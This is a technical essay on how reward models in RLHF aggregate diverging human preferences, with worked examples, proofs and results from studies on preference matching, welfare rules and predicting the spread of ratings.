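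Adjusting the penalty doesn't solve this. A larger penalty keeps the policy closer to the starting model's bias, while a smaller one exaggerates the raters' preference. At a penalty of 0.1, even a policy trained from an unbiased starting model favours A by about a million to one. Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing KL with another distance measure in the same broad family doesn't remove the bias.

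To see how lopsided real starting models are, the researchers tested two fairly small ones, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two responses to each prompt and compared the probabilities the model gave them. One response was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length explains part of this. A model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of one half, a response that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely.

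This makes the experiment weaker evidence about minorities than it first appears. A policy can express the same opinion in a vast number of wordings, so any one long wording can be very unlikely even if the opinion is common. To find out whether a minority's views have disappeared, a developer would need to sample many responses and count how often each view occurs.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse instead to the goal of maximising expected reward. On this account, the KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully. Both explanations fit the formula for the odds, which multiplies the starting model's odds by the effect of the reward. In the example with A and B, the starting odds are even, so the reward causes all of the concentration.

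The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces it, which makes the policy produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With scores of 3.4 for A and 3.2 for B, the policy would produce A 51.5% of the time and B 48.5%. But these proportions depend on where the scale starts. If the same ratings ran from 0 to 4, A's share would be 52.2%, and a scale centred on zero would give some responses negative rewards.

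### Matching the population's shares

Xiao and colleagues propose what they call preference matching. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. For two responses and a Bradley–Terry reward, this reproduces the raters' 80–20 split exactly, regardless of the starting model. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other bonus that depends only on the response's probability does this, except those that differ only by terms that don't affect training.

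A softmax over rewards fitted by squared error doesn't recover the share of people who prefer each response. Mean ratings of 3.4 for A and 3.2 for B would give A 55% and B 45%, however many people prefer each one. A mean rating combines how many people like a response with how much they like it, so we can't recover the proportion who like it from the mean alone.

The bonus causes another problem with real text, because it rewards variety of any kind and almost all possible strings of tokens are nonsense. When the researchers applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, the model's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Natural text scores low on this measure. They therefore restricted matching to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

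The restricted version reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The text became somewhat less natural, with perplexity rising from 4.82 to 5.64 in the Llama comparison. Average length rose from 108 tokens to 254. Entropy, the researchers' measure of how varied the output is, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method was intended to preserve a range of preferences. The researchers tested agreement with the reward model, not with people, so the experiment can't show whether any minority was better served.

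Even if a policy could match the 80–20 split perfectly, matching might be the wrong goal. We can check by comparing what users would get from that policy, from one that always writes A, and from one that always writes B.

| Policy | Majority's average rating | Minority's average rating | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Always B | 3 | 4 | 3.2 |
| A 80% of the time, B 20% | 3.8 | 1.6 | 3.36 |

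Under matching, a minority user still gets A four times out of five, and a majority user now sometimes gets B. Both groups are represented only across the full set of outputs, which no individual user sees.

Matching amounts to picking a random person for each response and giving everyone that person's favourite, which economists call a random dictatorship. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that this gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences, which is an advantage over averaging. It also proves that matching can lose almost all the achievable benefit when a few people feel strongly and most others lean weakly the other way. In Shirali and colleagues' example, matching would choose the offensive response 90% of the time, for an average value of −0.04 instead of 0.5. The loss was limited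 in the four sets of real preferences that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, because none had such an extreme pattern.

Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on questions of opinion with no single correct answer. It makes most sense when someone wants to see the range of opinion or will read many responses to the same prompt. Their example is a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat one, where it matters whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80. Even then, a single answer that reported the split would be more useful than one picked at random in proportion to it.

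### Does averaging produce a compromise nobody wants?

Critics often say that averaging serves an average person who doesn't exist. Gârbacea (2026) writes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that averaging produces responses that "partially satisfy everyone while fully satisfying no one", and compares it to making shoes in a single size.

A reward model averages the ratings of each response, not the responses themselves. Averaging people's shoe sizes would give a middle size, but if people rate each size instead, a middle size gets the highest average rating only if they rate it well enough.

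Suppose half of users want the shortest possible answer and half want the longest. Answer length runs from 0 to 1, and each person's rating falls from 5 at their ideal length to 1 at the opposite end. At distance $d$ from the ideal, the rating is $5-4d^k$, where $k$ sets the shape of the fall.

| How ratings fall | Mean rating at either extreme | A quarter of the way along | At the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
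| With the square of distance ($k=2$) | 3 | 3.75 | 4 |
| In proportion to distance ($k=1$) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| With the square root of distance ($k=\tfrac12$) | 3 | 2.27 | 2.17 |

When ratings fall with the square of distance, people hardly mind a small departure from their ideal, so the midpoint is a good compromise and everyone gives it a 4. When ratings fall in a straight line, any move between the two ideals gains one group as much as the other loses, so every answer in that range has the same average. When ratings fall with the square root of distance, even a small departure lowers the rating a lot, so an answer that delights half of users has a higher average than one that disappoints everybody. A policy trained on those scores would write very short and very long answers and avoid the middle.

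A compromise is harder to reach when the groups differ in size. Suppose 80% of users want short answers and the rest want long ones. If ratings fall with the square of the distance from each user's preferred length, the best answer lies a fifth of the way from the majority's preference to the minority's. The majority rates it 4.84 and the minority 2.44. If ratings fall in proportion to distance instead, the best answer is exactly what the majority wants, and the minority rates it 1. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, and she also expects the model to favour the majority's preference.

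The complaint about bland compromises often applies more to training on comparisons than to training on ratings, because comparisons rank responses by Borda count. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of user who want summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, so the mean favours the extremes. Training on comparisons favours the medium summary, even though no user values it above 1.

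The researchers found a similar difference in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They divided the participants by political leaning and, because nobody had rated the answers directly, used a model of how people choose to estimate how much each group valued each answer. The answer at the far end of the scale, "not at all likely", had the highest average value, while Borda count put the answer next to it first, although no group did.

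The shape that best describes real ratings probably depends on how far apart the groups' preferences are. People may tolerate an answer slightly longer than they like but give a 1 to any answer that is far too long, whatever its exact length. A midpoint can then suit two groups with similar preferences but not two groups with very different ones. A developer can check this by having both groups rate some intermediate responses. If the data contains only the extremes, the reward model has to interpolate the ratings in between.

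### The case for the average

If one policy has to serve everyone and the goal is the highest average rating, the mean ratings are all that training needs. Let $r_u(x,y)$ be user $u$'s rating of a response. The average user's expected rating is

$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r_u(x,y)\Big]=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[r_u(x,y)\big]$$

and the KL penalty doesn't depend on the user. A developer who knew every individual rating would therefore train the same policy as one who knew only the means. The information that the mean leaves out matters only to someone with a different goal.

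The best-known argument for this goal comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each user, and whoever chooses on the users' behalf, judges a gamble by its expected utility, and the chooser is indifferent between two options whenever every user is. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the chooser must then rank options by a weighted sum of the users' utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this theorem to justify considering only weighted sums.

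The proof starts from the requirement that the chooser rank two options equally if each user gets the same utility from both. The chooser's utility can therefore depend only on the list of users' utilities. A coin flip between two options gives each user the midpoint of their utilities for the two, and it must give the chooser the midpoint of its own. The same reasoning holds for gambles with other odds, using averages weighted by those odds. Only a weighted sum of the users' utilities, plus perhaps a constant, behaves this way for all gambles. The theorem applies naturally to policies because a policy is a gamble over responses.

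Getting from Harsanyi's theorem to the average rating takes two more assumptions. The first is that all users get equal weight, which most people would accept as a way of treating them impartially. The second is that ratings measure utility, which is harder to defend. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles. Suppose someone prefers a response they rate 3 to a coin flip between a 1 and a 5. Going from 1 to 3 then adds more to their utility than going from 3 to 5, so an average of ratings is not an average of utilities and understates how bad a 1 is for them.

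Shirali and colleagues arrive at the average with a different argument. A person's comparisons reveal only the differences between the values they assign to options, so adding a constant to all of those values changes none of their choices. A sensible rule for combining people's values should therefore give the same ranking whatever constant we add to each person's values. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums, such as the average, meet this requirement.

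The max-min rule, which picks the response that is best for the worst-served group, fails this test. With the original ratings it picks B, since the lowest group rating is 3 for B and 1 for A. If we add 5 to the value the minority places on each response, A is worth 4 to the majority and 6 to the minority, and B is worth 3 and 9. Max-min now picks A, even though both groups would still make the same choices. The change leaves A's lead in the mean at 0.2.

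This argument is strong for anyone who has only comparisons, though as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed, anonymous comparisons can't reliably reveal the average either. It is weaker for ratings. A minority rater who gives A a 1 has reported a level as well as a difference, and a developer who believes that people use the scale in roughly the same way can say that this rater is badly served. It would be odd for a developer to trust the scale enough to average the ratings but not enough to identify who is worst off.

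### What a sum ignores

The main objection to the average is that it ignores how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but many people would choose the even distribution. The even distribution also has higher Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them.

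We can compare Nash welfare with the mean for a large pool by taking the geometric mean of the ratings, which gives the same ranking as their product.

| Response | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 3.03 | 1 |
| B | 3.2 | 3.18 | 3 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.37 | 3.4 |

The geometric mean puts C first and A last. Like max-min, though, it depends on the levels of the ratings. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, A's product would be zero, because each minority rater would give it a 0.

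One argument against giving the minority's three-point loss more weight is that the average already counts it in full, so extra weight would count it twice. This is persuasive when the same people gain on some prompts and lose on others. Suppose the policy writes responses like A to many prompts. If a different 20% of users dislike each one, everyone's average rating over time is 3.4. If the same 20% dislike all of them, those users give a 1 every time and everyone else gives a 4. The reward model's scores are the same in both cases, but users' gains make up for their own losses only in the first.

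Gârbacea raises this problem for users who are in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style all at once. If 20% of people were in the minority on each of these and the three preferences were independent, 49% would be in the minority on at least one, but fewer than 1% on all three. The losses would then mostly be spread across many people. If preferences are correlated, as they may be among people who share a culture or a profession, more of the losses fall on the same people.

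Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how losses are distributed among real people. For each of 2,387 annotators in Zhang and colleagues' five-country data, they fitted a separate model of the person's preferences, using 15 features of the responses. They then calculated how each person would fare under the policy that is best on average. Some would do worse than if the system had picked between the two responses at random. The fitted preferences are approximations, and the researchers don't claim that 15 features are enough, so the result is better evidence that such people exist than of how many there are.

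They then required that nobody fall below a set level of benefit. This protected the people who had been harmed but lowered the average, more so as the requirement became stricter. Most of the drop came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with almost everyone else's.

The protected solution is also a weighted sum. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a minimum level of benefit has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's theorem can therefore still protect a minority by giving up equal weights. In the example with a 20% minority, B scores higher than A once each minority rater counts for more than one and a third majority raters. Shirali and colleagues defend equal weights as the natural choice, but they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.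 They call the decision as much social and political as technical.

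## Detecting disagreement by predicting the spread of ratings

A reward model can predict the probability of each of the five possible ratings instead of only their mean. A perfect model of this kind would predict that 80% of raters give A a 4 and 20% give it a 1, and that everyone gives C a 3 or a 4. A developer could then tell A and C apart without hiring many people to rate every response. Such models exist and work to a degree, but they are limited by how much of people's disagreement can be predicted from the text and by how few people rated each response in the training data.

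### How often raters disagree, and why

Disagreement in preference data was long hard to study because most public datasets had one annotator per item or gave only a combined label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual annotations for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For MultiPref, four annotators compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and either judged one slightly or significantly better or declared a tie. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response separately, so the researchers inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between their two ratings, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant. They also included the high-disagreement samples that NVIDIA had left out of its main release.

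A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the annotators did different tasks.

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

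| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
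| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

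That conclusion is plausible, but the percentages are rough. The three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6. They also inferred the causes from the responses. A reader can see that one answer is seven times as long as the other, but can't tell whether the annotator chose based on length.

### How single-score models treat disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, some with squared error and some with Bradley–Terry. They trained each kind once on combined labels and once on every individual annotation. On new pairs, they measured how strongly each model favoured the higher-scored response, using the gap between the two scores for squared error and the predicted chance that a person would choose that response for Bradley–Terry.

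| Type of pair | Squared error, combined labels (HelpSteer2) | Squared error, individual ratings (HelpSteer2) | Bradley–Terry, combined labels (MultiPref) | Bradley–Terry, individual labels (MultiPref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.81 | 0.68 | 79% | 67% |
| Agreed tie | 0.41 | 0.34 | 66% | 58% |
| Disputed | 0.71 | 0.57 | 80% | 66% |
| Disputed, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.83 | 0.69 | 82% | 69% |

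Training on individual annotations shrinks the reward gap between the two responses in both agreed and disputed pairs. Even then, the squared-error model gives slightly larger gaps to the most disputed pairs than to the agreed ones.

This is consistent with the proof that squared error learns the mean. A perfect model would give two responses equal scores if strong opposing preferences cancelled exactly, but often they don't. The models are also predicting scores for text whose ratings weren't in their training data. People probably disagree most strongly when two responses are visibly different, such as when one is far longer, and those differences can also affect a model's scores.

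The researchers then tested whether a small gap could warn of disagreement. They used AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The squared-error models scored 0.488 with combined labels and 0.481 with individual ratings. Much larger public reward models also failed to beat guessing on MultiPref, where one with 27 billion parameters scored 0.494 and one with 70 billion scored 0.400. A small gap can mean either that everyone finds the two responses equally good or that two groups have opposite preferences.

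Language models used as judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested could choose a tie, but it picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs annotators agreed on and 73.8% of the pairs they disagreed on.

### Training a model to predict the whole distribution

With individual ratings, a model can learn the distribution directly. It needs five outputs, $q_1$ to $q_5$, which are its probabilities for the five ratings. Training uses cross-entropy, which charges the model $-\log q_k$ when someone gives the rating $k$. If $p_k$ is the true share of raters who give $k$, the average loss is

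$$-\sum_k p_k\log q_k=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k+\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the model's prediction. The second is the KL divergence between the true shares and the predicted ones, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The best prediction is therefore the true share of each rating. The developer can still compute the mean from these shares, as $\sum_k k\,q_k$, so in principle nothing is lost by replacing squared error.

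A more compact option is to predict two numbers, a mean $f$ and a variance $v$, and to treat ratings as normally distributed. Apart from a constant, the loss for a rating $s$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log v+\frac{(s-f)^2}{2v}$$

Averaging over raters replaces $(s-f)^2$ with $\mathrm{Var}(S)+(f-m)^2$, where $m$ is the true mean. The loss is lowest when $f$ equals $m$ and $v$ equals $\mathrm{Var}(S)$. For A, that makes $f$ 3.4 and $v$ 1.44. A normal curve with this mean and variance puts 31% of raters between 2.5 and 3.5, the range that rounds to 3, but nobody gave A a 3.

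MultiPref has no ratings, so Zhang and colleagues fitted their mean-and-variance model to preference labels. The model predicts a mean and a variance for each response. From these, they calculate the distribution of the difference between the scores one person would give two responses. They count a difference of less than half a point as a tie, up to one and a half points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. They train the model to match the predicted shares of these labels to the annotators' actual shares as closely as possible. The calculation also accounts for the fact that people who tie two responses tend to judge them alike.

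| Reward model | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on individual ratings | 67.5% | 0.481 | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry on individual labels | 67.8% | 0.489 | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| Mean and variance | 68.4% | 0.582 | 66.4% | 0.615 |
| Five rating probabilities | 65.9% | 0.648 | – | – |

Accuracy here is how often the model gives the higher score to the response an annotator chose. Predicting a distribution reduces accuracy little or not at all, and it detects disputed pairs better than predicting a single score does. The best result, 0.648, is still modest. When comparing a disputed pair with an agreed one, the model would rank the agreed pair as more disputed about one time in three. That is good enough for deciding which responses to inspect first, but not for labeling any one response as disputed.

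The way a developer turns five probabilities into a measure of disagreement also matters. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the predicted share of 1s by the share of 5s. For A the true product is zero, because its supporters give it a 4. The variance doesn't have this problem, and neither does the Opposition Index from Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*:

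$$2\cdot\min(P_{\text{low}},P_{\text{high}})\cdot(1-P_{\text{mid}})$$

On a five-point scale, $P_{\text{low}}$ is the share of raters who give a 1 or 2, $P_{\text{mid}}$ the share who give a 3, and $P_{\text{high}}$ the share who give a 4 or 5. The index is 1 when raters split evenly between the two ends and 0 when either end has no raters.

| Response | Variance | Share of 1s × share of 5s | Opposition Index |
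|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.44 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

### Inferring a spread from comparisons

Most developers have comparisons and not ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning for them. The model gives every response a distribution of values instead of a single value, and training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the mean-and-variance version, the loss when someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is

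$$-\log\Phi(\Delta/\tau)$$

where $\Delta=\hat\mu(a)-\hat\mu(b)$ is the gap between the two predicted means, $\tau^2$ is the sum of the two predicted variances $\hat\sigma^2$, and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. A categorical version gives probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced values. It works out the chance that a value drawn for $a$ exceeds one drawn for $b$, counting ties as half.

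Comparisons contain some information about spread because a disputed response tends to win at a similar rate against good and bad responses. In the earlier example, 60% of people valued response X at 10 and 40% valued it at 0. X beat both Y and Z by 60 to 40, even though 90% of people preferred Y to Z. A large variance for X helps explain this pattern.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data in which the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. For higher options, half of the people valued the option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. The learned distributions were correctly wide for the options above 0.8, where people disagreed.

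For a whole dataset, they measure the effect of hidden context by

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma(a)^2]}$$

$r^2$ is the share of the variation in value that comes from differences between responses. The remainder, $1-r^2$, is attributed to hidden context. Models were trained on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, on the harmlessness part, and on both together without labels showing which objective each rater had followed.

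| Training data | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, with the objective hidden | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected that merging the two parts had added hidden context. But on the same helpfulness data, one version's estimate of the share of variation due to hidden context is 11% and the other's is 37%, so $r^2$ is comparable only between models of the same kind.

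$r^2$ also depends on how much the mean ratings differ between responses, so it doesn't measure disagreement alone. For A, B and C, whose means are almost the same, it is about 0.01. Adding response D, which everyone rates 2, raises it to 0.43, although the ratings of the other three haven't changed. A dataset with many plainly bad responses will therefore seem to contain less disagreement than one with only good responses.

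More fundamentally, the inferred spread depends on an assumption about how people choose. The loss uses only the ratio of the gap in means to the combined standard deviation, so doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged. The normal curve is also symmetric, which can cause errors when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 30% of raters belong to the minority, so that 70% choose A over B. Even with the correct variances, the model would estimate A's mean to be 0.76 points higher than B's, when B's is in fact 0.2 points higher. A categorical model can represent lopsided opinions, but many different sets of distributions may fit the same choices equally well.

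The loss also treats people's values for the two responses as independent, even though anyone who dislikes A likes B. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this version reached an AUROC of 0.573 on HelpSteer2 and 0.549 on MultiPref, and its accuracy fell to 57.4% and 53.3%. Their loss did better on both measures, probably because it also uses ties and the strength of each preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when the learned distributions are accurate.

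### Distributions with several peaks

A model that predicts only the mean and variance of a normal distribution cannot show that raters split into two camps, because a normal distribution has a single peak. Some more flexible models predict quantiles, such as the rating that 10% of raters fall below, but they predict each one separately and can put the 10% quantile above the 20% one. The diffusion reward model that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026 makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

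The method comes from image generators. During training, it takes a known rating $r_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$r_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the rating remains at noise level $t$. A small network receives the noisy rating $r_t$, the noise level $t$, and a language model's representation of the prompt and response, and learns to predict the noise. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which leaves one plausible rating. Repeating this from 32 random starting points gives 32 ratings, and their histogram is the predicted distribution.

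The network is also trained with squared error, so it learns the average noise for each noisy value, which is enough to recover separate peaks. When a lot of noise has been added to A's ratings, the best guess at the original rating is near 3.4. When little noise is left, a value of 3.9 almost certainly came from a 4 and a value of 1.2 from a 1, so the samples end up in two groups.

The ratings in HelpSteer2 often fall into groups. Wang and colleagues found that 43% of responses had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, and 24% had both low and high ratings. They compared the model's predictions with these ratings by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall distribution of ratings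 for every response.

For correctness, the model also had the lowest Wasserstein distance, at 0.85, but on two other distance measures it did slightly worse than the baseline that made the same prediction for everything.

The model predicted several peaks more often when people disagreed. It did so for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were within a point of each other, 56% of those with a wider range, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. A prediction of several peaks is therefore real but weak evidence of disagreement. When the model makes one, there is about a 53% chance that the response's ratings differ by more than a point, compared with 43% for a response picked at random.

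The extra flexibility doesn't seem to lower benchmark scores. The diffusion model averaged 66.2 across several benchmarks, while ArmoRM, a conventional model trained on the same ratings, averaged 62.3. For a single rating from 1 to 5, however, five probabilities can represent any distribution, so the simpler model is the natural place to start. Diffusion makes more sense for fine-grained scales or for predicting many attributes at once, such as the 19 that the diffusion model predicts.

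### Scoring by a low quantile

A developer can also use the predicted distribution to score responses more cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried scoring each response by its 0.01-quantile, the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt had one safe and one harmful response, and they counted how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher.

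| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the 0.01-quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
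| Categorical, scored by the 0.01-quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring answers by a low quantile works here because a harmful answer often does what the user asked. Raters judging helpfulness therefore rate it high while raters judging harmlessness rate it low, so the predicted distribution is wide and the score at its low quantile is low. The developer doesn't need to know which objective each rater had. Scoring answers by the mean of the predicted distributions did worse than a standard reward model, so the benefit comes from using the low quantile, not just from predicting a distribution.

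Wang and colleagues used a milder rule, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean. When their model picked the best of several responses, the rule raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point in every setting. The benchmarks measure how often the model picks the response labelled as better, so they barely test whether the rule protects people who disagree with the label.

| Response | Mean | Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 0.1-quantile |
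|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 2.92 | 1 |
| B | 3.2 | 3.04 | 3 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.20 | 3 |

Both cautious rules put A last, but they can disagree about other responses, because unusually high ratings increase the standard deviation just as unusually low ones do. If 80% of raters gave a response a 3 and 20% gave it a 5, its mean would be 3.4, like C's, with no rating below 3. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations would give it a score of 3.08, lower than C's, but its 0.1-quantile would be 3, the same as C's.

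A lower quantile can reflect the objections of a smaller group, but it is also more sensitive to careless raters. If 10% of ratings on a five-point scale are random clicks, about 2% of the ratings of every response are random 1s. The 0.01-quantile is then 1 for every response, so it can't be used to distinguish good responses from bad. The 0.1-quantile avoids this problem, but it doesn't reflect objections from a group much smaller than a tenth of the raters.

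### Why a wide spread is hard to interpret

A predicted distribution doesn't show who disagrees, or whether the same people dislike one response after another. Some of the predicted spread can also come from the model's errors rather than from disagreement. In the mean-and-variance model, the best $v$ for a given prediction $f$ is $\mathrm{Var}(S)+(f-m)^2$, so any error in the mean increases the predicted variance. A model with five outputs has the same problem. Suppose everyone gives one response a 2 and another a 4, and the model can't distinguish them. It will predict an even split between 2 and 4 for both, although nobody disagrees about either.

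Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice. When they set aside the 30% of decisions their model was least certain about, its accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness, and from 50.8% to 57.0% for picking correct answers to maths problems. A maths problem has a right answer, so the spread there must mostly reflect the model's uncertainty rather than people's tastes.

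Small samples also make disagreement hard to measure. With five random raters, the sample variance of A's ratings can only be 0, 1.8 or 2.7, while the true variance is 1.44. All five agree 33% of the time for A but only 9% of the time for C, because C's raters are more evenly divided between two neighbouring ratings. With five raters per response, C would look more disputed than A about 30% of the time, even though A's true variance is six times as large.

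A model can reduce this noise by learning from many similar responses, but only if disagreement is predictable from the text. Zhang and Çöltekin tested this on ratings of offensive language (about 4 annotators per item), hate speech (about 11) and toxic comments (about 5). The rank correlation between predicted and observed variance was about 0.3 to 0.45. Predicting the variance directly worked about as well as predicting the distribution of ratings first. The correlation was highest for hate speech, perhaps because having more annotators made the observed variance more reliable.

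Their models underestimated disagreement on the most polarised items, predicting an Opposition Index of around 0.4 when the true value was close to 1. Such items were rare in the training data, and part of the disagreement came from the annotators' backgrounds. A large language model might do better than the small text encoder they used, but no encoder can infer an annotator's background from a comment someone else wrote.

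If a dataset has one judgment per pair, a developer could ask a language model to simulate the missing raters. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama 3 judge each training pair ten times. They changed the Bradley–Terry loss so that the reward model would score two responses further apart when the ten judgments agreed. To test the model, they asked three people to estimate how many out of ten people would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several valid answers and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer.

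The improvement is small, and the test compares a model's estimate about the population with three people's estimates. Ten answers from one language model also reflect that model's own uncertainty, which may be low on questions where people disagree.

### Separating taste from carelessness

With only one rating per person, we can't tell whether low ratings come from a minority with different preferences or from raters who are inconsistent. A's ratings would look the same if there were no groups and every rater independently had an 80% chance of giving it a 4 and a 20% chance of giving it a 1. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that even one person's preferred answer can vary with the situation.

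Asking the same people again resolves this. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be one person's ratings of the same response on two occasions. If the person's view hasn't changed and the slips on the two occasions are independent, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(S_1,S_2)}_{\text{stable differences between people}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(S_1-S_2)^2\big]}_{\text{inconsistency}}$$

With a real minority, each person repeats their rating of A, so the inconsistency is zero and all of the 1.44 variance is stable. If the ratings are random, 32% of people give ratings three points apart on the two occasions. Half the average squared difference is then 0.5 × 0.32 × 9 = 1.44, so all of the variance is inconsistency.

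People may remember their first answer and repeat it, so the two ratings should be some time apart. Stable differences between raters aren't always matters of taste, because someone who doesn't notice a factual error may miss it both times.

### An audit of a reward model

A developer can check an existing reward model for hidden disagreement without replacing it. The developer must first keep every rating in its original form, along with an anonymous identifier for the rater and any group information raters agree to share. Even without demographics, identifiers can show whether the same people repeatedly dissent, if each person rates enough examples. HelpSteer2's annotators each labelled about 75 examples and MultiPref's about 225, which may be enough. Having some raters repeat a sample of their work also helps estimate how inconsistent their ratings are.

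The next step is to compute the model's signed error for each group on responses it didn't see in training. If $n_g$ is the number of ratings from group $g$, the signed error is

$$e_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\big(r(x_i,y_i)-s_i\big)$$

A positive value means the model overestimates how much the group likes the responses. For a squared-error model that has learned the means exactly, the errors in the example are as follows.

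| Response | Score | Signed error, majority | Signed error, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | −0.6 | +2.4 |
| B | 3.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| C | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.13 | +0.53 |

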